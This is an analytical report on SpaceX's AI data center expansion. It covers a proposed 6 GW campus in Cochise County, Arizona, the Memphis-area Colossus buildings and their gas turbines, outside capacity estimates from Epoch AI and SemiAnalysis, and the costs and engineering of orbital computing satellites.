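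A freeze would therefore mostly affect expansion. SpaceX's permit covers both the temporary turbines and their replacements, so the company can finish about half a gigawatt of computing without another air permit for power. A campus close to the size of the Memphis site would need new approval, unless SpaceX connected it to the grid. The legislature's regular session runs from January to the end of May 2027, and if it passes nothing, Hinojosa could keep the freeze in place or call a special session. SpaceX could try to get a second permit before 19 January, but it would have about six weeks, and the first permit took ten, most of them during Abbott's pause.

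## The Arizona site in the county application

On 30 October 2026 a company called Tombstone Resources asked Cochise County, in the southeastern corner of Arizona, for permission to build a data center that would use up to 6 GW of electricity. The application did not name SpaceX. In a letter of 24 November, SpaceX confirmed that it owns Tombstone and "will build, own and operate the campus" (De Leon 2026, *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing*). The project, also known as Colossus 3, would be the largest data center in Arizona, according to Migoya in *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona*.

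### What SpaceX asked to build

The application covers 747 acres along US Highway 191, about 80 miles east of Tucson. The site is next to the Apache Generating Station, which burns coal and natural gas, and close to the Willcox Playa, a dry lakebed where tens of thousands of sandhill cranes spend the winter. SpaceX wants to put up as many as nine computing buildings in four stages. EconoTimes reports that Cochise County had not independently checked these details by mid-November.

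*Arizona's Attorney General Wants SpaceX's $50 Billion AI Data Center Vote Delayed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the campus would need 1.5 GW at start-up. If the four stages are equal, each would need about that much. These figures cover the whole campus's electricity demand, including cooling. At Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.3 between total power and computing power, the first stage would run about 1.15 GW of computing equipment, roughly the size of the Memphis hub last spring. The full campus would run about 4.6 GW of computing equipment, or 2.7 times SpaceX's total at the end of September.

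The reporting on the application gives no opening dates. County staff want to make each stage wait for letters from the local power suppliers, so the schedule depends mostly on electricity. SpaceX has not named a customer either. It promises to "own and operate" the campus, but it also owns and operates the data centers it rents to Anthropic, so the chips could run either Grok or Claude.

Davis reports in *SpaceX nearly doubles size of proposed data center campus in Cochise County* that SpaceX now wants a larger site of 1,351 acres. At the original density of 8 MW per acre, that much land would hold almost 11 GW. But SpaceX may want the extra land for batteries and substations, or to keep the buildings farther from neighbors.

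### When SpaceX acquired the land

The date of SpaceX's first purchase or option in Cochise County is not public. SpaceX had not finished buying the 1,351 acres by early December, when county staff wrote that it "owns or is buying" them (De Leon, 2026, *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions*). EconoTimes reports that Tombstone applied on behalf of Arizona Electric Power Cooperative and Southline Transmission. Developers often apply on behalf of a landowner, so those two companies may have owned part of the site at the end of October.

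SpaceX was probably studying Arizona well before then. Its proposal came with a traffic study, a letter from a power cooperative and a priced four-phase plan for grid upgrades, which usually take months to prepare. The search could have overlapped with the Texas search that The Information described in July. The Information's sources might not have known about Arizona, or might have known only about the Texas part of a wider search. The deeds and Tombstone's company registration should narrow down the date.

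Cochise County began work on a data center ordinance in January, but this is not a useful clue about SpaceX's search. *Docket R-26-01 (Data Centers)* (McLachlan, 2026), a memo by the official who proposed the ordinance, attributes it to the rapid growth of data centers in Arizona and nationwide.

### How electricity would reach the campus

SpaceX plans to take its power from the public grid, unlike in Texas. Two nonprofit utilities that belong to their customers would be involved. Sulphur Springs Valley Electric Cooperative serves homes and businesses in the area, and Arizona Electric Power Cooperative supplies wholesale power. The plan works like this:

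1. SpaceX pays in advance for new power lines and substations, which the cooperatives will own. It estimates the cost at $3.6 billion, including about $0.5 billion for the first phase.
2. SpaceX and Arizona Electric Power Cooperative buy wholesale electricity from across the Western grid.
3. Sulphur Springs delivers the electricity under an agreement that the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, has to approve first.
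4. The two cooperatives confirm that enough power is available before SpaceX connects each stage.

The later phases look much harder to connect to the grid than the first. If the first phase is 1.5 GW, its grid upgrades would cost about $0.3 billion per GW, compared with $0.7 billion per GW for the rest, presumably because existing lines can carry more of the load at the start. Davis reports in *SpaceX data center near Willcox eyes solar, wind power, utility executive says* that the campus would eventually need new transmission lines, which often take many years to approve and build.

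The role of the Apache station is unclear. According to Occhino, SpaceX says the station would grow from about 1 GW to more than 6 GW, but SpaceX wrote in its November letter that Apache is not directly contracted to serve the campus. The $3.6 billion upgrade budget covers lines and substations, not new generation, and would be too little for 5 GW of new gas plants anyway. The 6 GW may be the amount of power the grid equipment at Apache could carry after the upgrades, not the amount the station would generate.

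It is also unclear what kind of power SpaceX would buy. One utility executive expected it to be mostly solar and wind, but another utility chief told Davis in *Utility CEO* that SpaceX would not commit to renewable energy in writing. SpaceX has also proposed up to 24 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which could run the full campus for four hours. That would help on a hot evening but would not last through the night. Solar farms in the Southwest produce roughly 30% of their rated output on average, so SpaceX would need about 20 GW of panels to supply the campus from solar alone.

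The full 6 GW would be nearly two-thirds of the record demand that Arizona Public Service, a utility with about 1.5 million customers, reached this summer, which implies a record of a little over 9 GW. This comparison slightly understates the burden, because the utility nears its peak only on the hottest days, while a data center uses a lot of power all year. Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes also points out that the campus's 1.5 GW at start-up exceeds Arizona Electric Power Cooperative's total generating capacity. The full 6 GW would equal about 18% of Arizona's 2024 generating capacity.

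### SpaceX's promises to residents

SpaceX's promise about water is the best supported. The campus would use dry cooling, which circulates liquid through sealed pipes and releases the heat to the air. SpaceX estimates in the application that the campus would use 7 to 10 acre-feet of water a year (about 2 to 3 million gallons), mostly for drinking and restrooms. That is enough for a few dozen homes at most. County staff have proposed conditions that would forbid new wells for the campus anywhere in the Willcox groundwater basin and ban the use of groundwater for cooling.

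But SpaceX exaggerated when it advertised "no industrial water use" on X. The one-time fill of the cooling system would take another 3 to 6 million gallons, and construction and power generation would also need water. SpaceX told De Leon that it would prefer to fill the system with recycled wastewater from the Apache station, or else truck in non-drinking water (*At Cochise town hall, Mayes says she'll help write a bill*, 2026). The city of Willcox wants SpaceX to offset twice the water it uses by paying nearby farms to pump less.

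The promise of lower electricity bills is much weaker. On 12 November SpaceX told the public that cooperative members' bills could fall by up to 20%. Less than two weeks later it was advertising cuts of up to 40% for residential customers of Sulphur Springs. The application gives a range of 10% to 40%. A large customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid, but it can also raise them by driving up the price of wholesale power. Sulphur Springs wrote that the benefits "are not guaranteed", because they depend on state approval and on agreements the companies are still negotiating.

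Riley Trettle, who runs SpaceX's energy and supercomputer department, also predicted a 20% cut in property taxes at a community meeting. A $50 billion campus could add a lot to the local tax base, but whether residents pay less depends on how much of the new revenue the county and other local governments spend.

The application lists 1,000 permanent jobs, but that total includes on-site contractors and depends on SpaceX completing all four stages. SpaceX called them "local" jobs on X, which residents at Mayes's town hall on 3 December doubted. The 5,500 construction jobs are an estimate for the busiest period.

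Focal News' *SpaceX Expands Cochise County Data Center Request to 1,300 Acres* (2026) reports that residents also complained that the details kept changing, citing taller buildings, round-the-clock construction and different forecasts of the savings. The advertised bill cuts did change, which supports at least the complaint about savings.

### Who pays if the campus stays partly empty

SpaceX could build the grid connection and then fill only part of the campus, for example if customers use their 90-day exit clauses. It has offered to pay for the grid upgrades in advance and to post financial security before it receives power. If the final agreement includes both terms, the cooperatives' other members should not have to repay the $3.6 billion.

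They could still face other costs. The cooperatives would own the new lines and substations, so they would probably have to maintain them. Arizona Electric Power Cooperative might also sign long contracts for power that SpaceX later doesn't need. It could resell the power, but at a loss if prices had fallen. The amount of security and any minimum monthly payment therefore matter more than who pays for construction, and neither figure is public.

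The service agreement would also be with SpaceX's subsidiary. A creditor normally cannot collect a subsidiary's debts from its parent company, so the cooperatives would want either a guarantee from SpaceX itself or security large enough to cover their commitments. The Corporation Commission could require one or the other when it reviews the agreement.

Mayes, who used to sit on that commission, told the town hall that she did not believe any of SpaceX's promises were in an enforceable agreement. "You better get it in writing," she said. She cited Colossus 1 in Memphis, where she said the company had promised to use utility power and then installed gas turbines when it didn't want to wait. SpaceX told De Leon the same day that Arizona would have "no gas turbines and no on-site power plant".

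The backup generators in the current plan would run on natural gas and provide about 10 MW per building, or 90 MW in total. That is 1.5% of the campus's full demand, too little to run the campus. But none of the 13 conditions De Leon describes rules out turbines if the grid connection is late. SpaceX would need further permits to install them, so the county and state would have some chance to object.

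### What the county decides on 9 December

The ordinance that county staff presented in *Zoning Text Amendment Public Hearing* (2026) requires a special use authorization for every data center in Cochise County. The county's Planning and Zoning Commission will hold a public hearing and vote on SpaceX's request on 9 December. Its decision is final unless someone appeals to the Board of Supervisors, the county's elected governing body.

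County staff recommend approval. They judge requests on ten points, and found that this one meets six and partly meets two, while the other two do not apply. They concede that dust and noise "are incapable of being fully mitigated" on a project this large. They would let SpaceX build cooling equipment and water tanks up to 80 feet high, where the usual limit is 30, and cover half the site instead of a quarter. SpaceX would also have to prepare a fire plan, since the site is outside any fire district, and train its own crew for electrical and battery fires.

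Most of the public response has been against the project. Besides the petition with 2,400 signatures that Reuters reported, staff received more than 1,000 comments, which they described as "overwhelmingly opposed". The letters against the campus fill 2,672 pages, and those in favor fill 216. Staff still listed public input among the six points that the request meets, perhaps because they were checking whether people had been able to comment. Supporters include the area's three state legislators and the mayor of Benson, a nearby city.

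On 19 November Mayes asked the commission to delay its vote until state and federal agencies had finished their reviews or, failing that, to keep the permit from taking effect until SpaceX had every approval. SpaceX replied that the vote itself would not switch on the power, and that a delay would only push back the later decisions. This is partly true, because the Corporation Commission will review the power agreement either way. But the county has more leverage before it approves the campus than after, and the answers to Mayes's questions about electricity affect whether the site is suitable at all.

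On 1 December the supervisors voted 3-0 to tell Mayes that her request deserved "no more consideration than any other letter from a private citizen" (De Leon, 2026, *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter*). The same three supervisors would hear an appeal, so opponents would probably struggle to win one.

The amount of land the vote will cover is not entirely clear. Staff recommend authorizing the original 747 acres, but the authorization would let them add land later without another vote if the change did not make things noticeably worse for neighbors. Focal News reports that SpaceX has since filed a 175-page application for the larger site, after the deadline for written comments. Residents can still speak at the hearing, though they will have had only a few days to read the application.

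If the commission approves the campus, SpaceX will still need several other decisions before it can open:

- The state and county have to issue permits for clearing the land, controlling dust and stormwater, and connecting the site to the highway.
- The supervisors have to sign a contract with SpaceX on who pays for roads and emergency services. Without it, the county will not issue the first building permit.
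- The Corporation Commission has to approve the power agreement.

Mayes has also promised to help write a bill that would pause new data centers across Arizona. The legislature meets in January, and the governor would have to sign the bill. A county permit might protect SpaceX from the pause, depending on the bill's wording, so the company has another reason to want a vote in December.

### Why Arizona looks so much cheaper than Texas

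SpaceX's announced prices work out to about $8 billion per GW in Arizona and $32 billion per GW in Texas, based on the power each campus would need or be allowed to generate. The gap is just as wide for computing equipment alone.

| | Cochise County | Starbase |
|---|---|---|
| Announced price | About $50 billion | About $24 billion |
| Power | 6 GW requested | 0.75 GW permitted |
| Price per GW of power | $8.3 billion | $32 billion |
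| Computing equipment that power could run | 4.6 GW | 0.58 GW |
| Price per GW of computing | $11 billion | $42 billion |

The Arizona price almost certainly doesn't cover a finished campus full of chips. Even Cape Fear Advisors' lowest estimate, $22.5 billion per GW of computing, is twice as high. The full campus would cost about $104 billion at that rate and about $230 billion at the $50 billion per GW that SemiAnalysis uses.

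The $50 billion might not include the chips. At about 30% of the total cost, the buildings, power and cooling for 4.6 GW would come to between $31 billion and $69 billion, depending on the estimate, and SpaceX's figure is in the middle of that range. The company would have a reason to leave out the chips if customers or investors would own them, as in the deal that Goldman Sachs was discussing with Apollo.

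But the $50 billion could equally be the price of the first stage, including its chips. By the same estimates, 1.15 GW of computing would cost $26 billion to $58 billion. SpaceX described the investment on X as "$50B+", which fits either explanation.

The private power plant in Texas explains only a little of the gap in cost per GW. Even at $3 billion per GW, a high estimate, the temporary and permanent turbines together would cost about $4.4 billion, and the rest of the campus would still cost $26 billion per GW of power. Some of the $24 billion might also pay for capacity beyond the current air permit, but to match the Arizona price, the full amount would have to cover about 2.9 GW, nearly four times what SpaceX can now generate in Texas.

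The documents don't show which explanation is right. De Leon, who used an AI model to draft his comparison of SpaceX's claims with its application and then edited the draft, found no total price in the application. But according to Occhino, SpaceX projects a one-time sales tax benefit of $250 million, which is 0.5% of $50 billion. Arizona counties can charge a general sales tax of up to 0.5%, so if the benefit is the county's share, SpaceX may have applied the tax to the whole investment. That would suggest that the application and the announcement use the same total, but it wouldn't show whether the money would buy chips for one stage or empty buildings for four.

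## What regulators and outside analysts have counted

While SpaceX looked for land in Texas, it kept building around Memphis, where it started at least three more data centers in 2026, nicknamed Minihard, Gun Range and Spam. Outsiders have followed the work through city votes, state inspections and satellite images. Similar evidence gives a rough check on how much SpaceX could build elsewhere.

### The new buildings around Memphis

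Minihard is next to the first Colossus 2 building, on Tulane Road in Memphis. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, the walls started going up in March, and the building would probably take about five months. They describe it as Musk's first data center on empty land, so it is a better guide than the converted warehouses to how fast SpaceX could build in Texas or Arizona. Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center*, reported on 30 July that Musk appeared to have acknowledged the building. SpaceX had been working on it for about four months by then, so the company's silence about other sites in Texas is weak evidence that there are none.

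Gun Range is almost certainly the 51-acre site at 8425 Tulane Road in Southaven, where the city's police and fire departments used to train. *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026) reports that Southaven gave the land to MZX Tech, a SpaceX affiliate, in return for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new city facilities. On 1 September the aldermen approved the design of a data center there of about 660,000 square feet. Charlie Hoots, the only alderman to vote against it, complained that "a lot of stuff is going on and nothing is finished". In the Brownsville deal three days earlier, SpaceX also offered money for public works to get a decision it wanted on land.

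The Spam data center is named after a factory that makes the canned meat. For *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, Harress (2026) asked SpaceXAI, eight city officials and the state regulator about the project, and none of them answered. Musk then wrote on X that Gun Range should be operational by the end of November and Spam in December. Harress writes that the data center will "eventually" replace the factory, which is hard to reconcile with a December opening unless the first part is built beside the factory.

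The Russian trade site ServerNews followed both projects. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) places them in Southaven, which brings the total around Memphis to six data centers, including Colossus 1. The other five make up Colossus 2:

| Building | Location | What was there before | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrohard | 5420 Tulane Road, Memphis | Warehouse | Operational |
| Macrohardrr | 2400 Stateline Road, Southaven | Warehouse | Under construction in early September |
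| Minihard | 5414 Tulane Road, Memphis | Empty land | Under construction in early September |
| Gun Range | 8425 Tulane Road, Southaven | Police and fire training ground | Due by the end of November |
| Spam | Southaven | Meat factory | Due in December |

It is not clear who will use which building. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of Colossus 2 as a whole.

Gun Range and Spam, the two newest buildings at Colossus 2, could be about half a gigawatt each. SemiAnalysis estimates that Colossus 2 will have 2.4 GW by the end of the year, up from 0.4 GW in January, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Subtracting about 0.95 GW for the site in June and just under 0.5 GW for Minihard leaves about 1 GW for the two buildings, assuming all the figures measure the same kind of power, which they may not.

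### The turbines in Southaven

Most of the electricity for these buildings comes from the gas turbines in Southaven. Many are temporary units that the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality has exempted from air permits for a year. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* gives the regulator's counts, which can be compared with those of outside analysts:

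| Date in 2026 | Turbines | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| January | 27 | xAI |
| May | 46 | State regulator |
| Mid-May | About 59 | Cleanview, from satellite images |
| June | 60 | State regulator |
| July | 69 | State regulator |

The July count was more than double the number xAI had acknowledged in January. The company's figure was probably right at the time, since 42 of the 69 turbines arrived in 2026, but it then added turbines much faster than it publicly disclosed.

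Estimates of the plant's capacity differ more than the counts do. Scientific American puts the 69 turbines at about 1,775 MW, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put them at more than 1,200 MW. The two estimates may assume different turbine sizes. SemiAnalysis had put the first 27 turbines at about 495 MW, or 18 MW each, and 69 turbines of that size would produce a little over 1,200 MW. Scientific American's total implies nearly 26 MW each.

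The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April. It argues that dozens of portable turbines working together are a single power plant, which would need a permit under the federal Clean Air Act. In May it asked the court for an injunction and estimated that 33 of the turbines could emit 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The Environmental Protection Agency had said in January that temporary turbines might still need permits if their emissions were high enough.

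SpaceXAI did not respond to Scientific American's repeated requests for comment. The US Justice Department has sided with the company and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official said in a sworn statement that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. These arguments concern the consequences of stopping the turbines, not whether the turbines needed a permit. According to a ServerNews headline from early November, SpaceX had failed to get rid of the suit.

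The company reached an agreement with Mississippi on 30 July, just before the oldest turbines hit their one-year limit. Thirteen of them can run until the end of 2026, because the permanent plant is late. SpaceX has to retire the rest in stages as the permanent turbines start up, and the newest can stay until July 2027. Environmental groups are also challenging the permit for the permanent plant.

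Mississippi also accuses the company of building data centers without the right permits. *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties of $25,000 a day, that $6.1 million is at stake, and that the company wants to settle all the allegations together. The fine would hardly matter to SpaceX, which receives about that much from Anthropic every three and a half hours under their May contract.

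### Whether the dispute sent SpaceX elsewhere

An injunction would matter far more than a fine because it could cut off most of Colossus 2's power. Local governments are also becoming less welcoming. In August, the Memphis City Council gave initial approval to a pause on new data centers, and Olive Branch, a city near Southaven, restricted them. The legal risk and local resistance give the company good reason to build its next gigawatt of capacity elsewhere.

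SpaceX does not appear to have said that the dispute led it to Texas or Arizona, and Scientific American does not suggest it either. The company also kept expanding in Southaven, which suggests it did not want to leave. It got approval for the Gun Range design four months after the NAACP sued, and *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that it has been trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to deal with noise complaints and partly to house construction workers.

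SpaceX's plans for the new campuses reduce the risk of the same dispute. The Starbase permit caps nitrogen oxides at 248 tons a year, a tenth of the NAACP's estimate for 33 turbines in Southaven, and SpaceX has promised not to build a power plant in Arizona. But it would have had to satisfy regulators in Texas and Arizona anyway. And it had not become much more cautious, since it started installing turbines at Starbase before it had the permit.

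Electricity supply is a stronger reason than the lawsuit to look elsewhere. The permanent Southaven plant will have 41 turbines totaling about 1.2 GW. Epoch AI assumes a company like SpaceX needs 1.4 GW of total power for each gigawatt of computing hardware, so the plant could run about 0.86 GW of hardware. That is slightly less than Colossus 2 already had in June. Once the temporary turbines are gone, Minihard, Gun Range and Spam will need power from the grid or another plant.

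On 29 November, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was getting a 500-kilovolt connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal utility, and that the connection would add almost 1 GW of grid power. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that TVA has not stated how much power it will supply, when, or over which line, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. Earlier that month, ServerNews had counted 1.2 GW of grid power as already arriving, which now looks premature.

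Even if Musk is right, the permanent turbines and the new connection would supply only about 2.2 GW, less than the 2.4 GW planned for Colossus 2 at the end of this year. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SpaceX is installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which would cover a constant shortfall of 300 MW for only about 20 hours. SpaceX could seek permits for more turbines, but the Memphis area does not currently have enough secure power for the buildings already under way, let alone for most of the 2027 target.

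### How Epoch AI arrived at 946 MW

Epoch AI has two ways of estimating a data center's IT power, which is the power available for all its computing hardware. Its *Methodology* describes both in detail.

The first uses the cooling equipment, which limits how many computers can run. Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of cooling in satellite images and count the units and fans. They use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, then add up the estimates and subtract a share for heat from other equipment.

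The second method starts with the chips:

*IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14*

The factor of 1.14 covers the other computing hardware. Epoch AI considers this method more reliable, but it needs a chip count, which usually has to come from the company.

The two methods agreed well for the first part of Colossus 2. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers there, enough for about 200 MW. SpaceX's prospectus later described a first cluster of about 110,000 processors that used about 210 MW. Multiplying 210 MW by 1.14 gives Epoch AI's figure of 239 MW.

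The 946 MW estimate also comes from the chip method, so it is less independent than it looks. The prospectus lists clusters of 210 MW, 220 MW and more than 400 MW, which add up to about 830 MW. Multiplying that by 1.14 gives 946 MW. Epoch AI used images from June to check whether the site had enough equipment. Its estimates of the site's cooling and power were both slightly too low for 946 MW, but well within the margin of error. The images support SpaceX's claim that it could run that many chips, but they don't show that the chips were there.

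The estimate is also old. Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW in its ranking of 6 November, although SpaceX had reported an increase of 0.3 GW across the company since June, probably much of it at Colossus 2. The ranking put the site second to the 1,037 MW campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW in early 2027, when a third building should be complete. That building had half a roof in June, so it is probably Minihard. The forecast does not seem to include Gun Range or Spam.

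*Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) attributes to Epoch AI an estimate of 1.29 GW and 670,000 chips for all of Colossus. The article appeared on a trading website and is not a strong source, but its total fits Epoch AI's other figures. Removing the extra 14% leaves 1.13 GW, about a fifth below the 1.4 GW of nameplate compute that SpaceX reported for the end of June. The chip count is 100,000 lower than Cleanview's. If the lower count is right, SpaceX was renting out about half of its GPUs in July.

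Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2 in June, that gives a range of about 680 MW to 1.3 GW. Larger errors are possible when researchers misidentify equipment. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

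Outside estimates can still reveal a large exaggeration. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Musk announced the site had reached 1 GW, based on 550,000 chips, when Epoch AI could see cooling for only 350 MW. In late September he still gave 550,000 as the number of chips in use, so the earlier announcement probably described a plan.

### SemiAnalysis's 3.6 GW under construction

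SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, along with local government records and information about equipment orders. On 3 November, Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction at several sites, old and new. They had identified more than 9 GW of possible capacity in total and thought SpaceX's 2027 target was achievable.

SemiAnalysis does not give a separate figure for Starbase in that summary. On 14 September, it had told subscribers about more than 2 GW of new sites at Colossus 2 and Starbase combined. If Gun Range and Spam accounted for about 1 GW at Colossus 2, Starbase would account for another gigawatt or more, at least twice what its air permit could comfortably support. SemiAnalysis may have been counting later phases. Still, it had identified Starbase as a data center site almost two months before the city disclosed the project.

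If none of the 3.6 GW under construction was already running at the end of September, it would bring SpaceX to 5.3 GW, about 40% of the 13 GW Musk wants by the end of 2027. All the sites SemiAnalysis had identified would bring the company to around 9 GW, or more if that figure excludes existing data centers. SpaceX has a year to start more projects, and judging by Minihard, a building begun next summer could still open in time. The Cochise County campus, which SpaceX had only just applied to build, could also supply part of the difference.

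"Under construction" can also mean a building with no chips in it. SemiAnalysis warns that GPUs start work some time after a data center is ready for them. ServerNews noted in November that structures had gone up on recently bare ground at Gun Range and Spam, but that the racks might not be inside yet. Computing equipment is also most of the cost. Epoch AI estimates $12 billion per GW for construction and $26 billion per GW for computing equipment. At those rates, the buildings for 3.6 GW would cost about $43 billion and filling them another $94 billion. The buildings alone would cost more than SpaceX's total capital expenditure for the second and third quarters combined, and the company would probably need outside financing to fill them quickly.

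SemiAnalysis depends on paying subscribers, who may cancel if they lose money on a bad forecast. That gives it a reason to be accurate, but also a reason to emphasize dramatic numbers and its own successes. It says it warned clients on 23 June, six weeks before Musk gave his August target, that suppliers were discussing an order for 5 to 10 GW in 2027. Only subscribers can check this claim. If it is true, SpaceX was planning an expansion far too large for Memphis a month before The Information reported the search.

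### Another possible site in Texas

Knuhtsen and colleagues also expect SpaceX to build a data center at TeraFab, the chip factory planned for Grimes County, northwest of Houston. They cite a recording of SpaceX representatives talking to county officials, and they think SpaceX would rent the computing power to others.

This could explain the job advertisements in Conroe, in the next county, much better than the chip factory alone. It would also fit The Information's report that SpaceX had looked at several sites in Texas. But SemiAnalysis calls the project only "likely", and SpaceX has not announced it. The company could also have discussed a data center with the county as one of many options. xAI reportedly considered eight locations around the country before it chose Memphis in 2024.

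### The turbines SpaceX has bought

Analysts can also check the 2027 target against power equipment, because sites without a large grid connection can't run more computers than their turbines can power. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that Musk controls more than 8 GW of power supply, less than the capacity of the data centers they expect SpaceX to build. They also say SpaceX now builds so quickly that it often arranges the power after construction starts.

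Wang, in *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*, gives a similar total in a blog post from July:

- Twelve turbines of 380 MW each on order from Doosan, a South Korean manufacturer, or about 4.5 GW.
- About 1 GW a year from APR Energy and a joint venture with Caterpillar, or 2 GW by 2028.
- About 2 GW already installed.

That comes to 8.5 GW. Wang also credits SpaceX with 60% to 70% of the mobile turbines from Solaris, another supplier, but does not add a separate amount for them. He is enthusiastic about Musk's companies and cites no contracts, so his numbers are less reliable than the regulator's counts. The purchase of APR Energy is better supported. ServerNews reports that Musk paid $1 billion for the company, which owns a fleet of mobile gas and diesel generators.

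After cooling and other overhead, 8.5 GW of generation would run about 6 GW of computing hardware, less than half of the 2027 target. Wang's estimate also relies on equipment that may not arrive until 2028. Grid power could add to the total, especially in Arizona, but to reach the target it would have to supply more than the turbines do. Wang reports that Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas made a lower forecast than Musk's in the same period, expecting about 8 GW of SpaceX data centers in 2028 and 16 GW in 2030, with very little of it in space.

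The Doosan turbines are too big for any plant that SpaceX has described in detail. The permanent units in Southaven average about 29 MW, the largest in the Starbase permit are 89 MW, and Arizona is not supposed to have a power plant. If Wang is right about the order, SpaceX has bought enough generation for more than 3 GW of computing but has not said where the turbines will go. They could go to a later phase at Starbase, to Grimes County, or to a site that SpaceX has not made public.

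## Cost and engineering studies of data centers in orbit

SpaceX's long-term answer to the shortage of power on the ground is Starmind, which would put AI computers in orbit, where the sun almost always shines. Starmind cannot replace new land yet, because SpaceX has not launched any AI satellites and, even on Musk's schedule, they would add little computing power before 2028. He wants about 10 GW more on the ground in 2027. How long SpaceX will need its ground campuses after that depends on what the satellites can do and what they cost.

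### The AI1 satellite

AI1, the first Starmind satellite, is roughly one data center rack with its own power plant and cooling system. According to SpaceX's *Starmind* web page, it has 120 kW of computing power on average and 150 kW at peak. The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* compares it to one Nvidia GB300 rack, which draws about 140 kW.

Solar panels make up most of the structure, which is 70 meters wide and 20 meters high once it unfolds. Tom's Hardware reports that they produce 250 watts per square meter, so meeting the peak load would take about 600 square meters. SpaceX plans to use sun-synchronous orbits, which can keep a satellite above the line between day and night. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a cost study for SemiAnalysis, estimates that a satellite in such an orbit spends no more than 35 minutes a day in the Earth's shadow. A satellite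 in an ordinary low orbit is in the dark about 40% of the time, so it needs far more batteries.

Lasers connect the satellites to each other and to Starlink, which sends the results down to Earth. The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* describes a payload that can hold chips from different companies, though SpaceX has since chosen a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack.

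Cooling is harder than the cold of space suggests. There is no air to carry heat away, so the satellite has to radiate it as infrared light:

*heat shed = emissivity × σ × area × temperature⁴*

Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates, σ is a physical constant, and the temperature is in kelvins. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Musk for the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, assumes in his published notes on orbital computing that radiators run at 60°C, which would shed about 640 watts per square meter of surface. AI1's radiators are double-sided, so 150 kW would take about 120 square meters of panel, ignoring any heat they absorb from the sun and the Earth. At 80°C the panels could be a fifth smaller, so chips that can run hotter would save weight.

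Nishball and colleagues call cooling the largest structural constraint on orbital computing. The International Space Station's radiators, which use 30-year-old technology, cost at least $340 million and remove only 70 kW, about half of what one AI1 would produce. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* gives a more optimistic estimate, that carbon fiber radiators with special coatings could shed 13 to 28 times as much heat per kilogram as the station's and make up 2% to 5% of a data center's total cost. Manufacturers have made prototype panels with suitable properties, but nobody has deployed radiators this good at the necessary scale.

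### The work that suits satellites

Satellites are much better suited to inference than to training a large model. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, so a slow or interrupted connection holds up all of them. Patel notes that Starlink's laser links carry 100 gigabits per second, compared with 400 for a link between servers in a ground data center. Google researchers think existing parts could reach 10,000 gigabits per second, so the speed problem may be solvable.

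The satellites' movement is a harder problem because those at different altitudes travel at different speeds and drift apart. The Google researchers therefore proposed flying 81 of them in a tight group at one altitude. A group of 81 AI1s would have just under 10 MW of computing power. The training cluster that Musk wants on the ground by June 2027 would use at least 700 MW, about as much as 70 of these groups. According to Patel, even the most optimistic analysts don't claim that orbital data centers will do training.

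Inference avoids most of this, because one satellite can answer a request alone if the model fits in its rack. The answers are also small. Patel estimates that 100 GW of inference with a very large model would produce about 230 gigabytes of text per second, which 19 of today's Starlink laser links could carry. He estimates that the journey through space would add at most 50 milliseconds, while Nishball and colleagues put the added delay at 30 to 80 milliseconds each way when several satellites have to relay the data. A person might notice the delay in a voice conversation, but it would hardly matter for an AI agent that works for ten minutes before replying.

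Reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, could partly move to orbit. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. Satellites might generate these attempts and send them to a ground data center that updates the model.

Repairs are a problem for any kind of work. Nishball and colleagues report that 3% to 6% of the GPUs in a ground cluster need a technician each year. If each AI1 has 72 GPUs, a gigawatt in orbit would have about 600,000. At the ground rate, 18,000 to 36,000 of them would fail each year with nobody there to replace them. Musk's answer to Patel was to run the chips on the ground first, so that the faulty ones fail before launch. That should help, but it leaves the most expensive part of the satellite idle while SpaceX packs and launches it. Radiation seems to be a smaller worry. In Google's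 tests, its chips survived nearly three times the dose they would receive in five years before showing permanent damage.

### How many satellites and launches a gigawatt needs

SpaceX would need about 8,300 satellites of 120 kW each to provide 1 GW of computing. Matching the 4.6 GW of computing equipment planned for the Cochise County campus would take about 38,000 satellites, nearly four times as many as Starlink had in June. Matching the campus's full 6 GW, which includes power for cooling and other overhead, would take 50,000.

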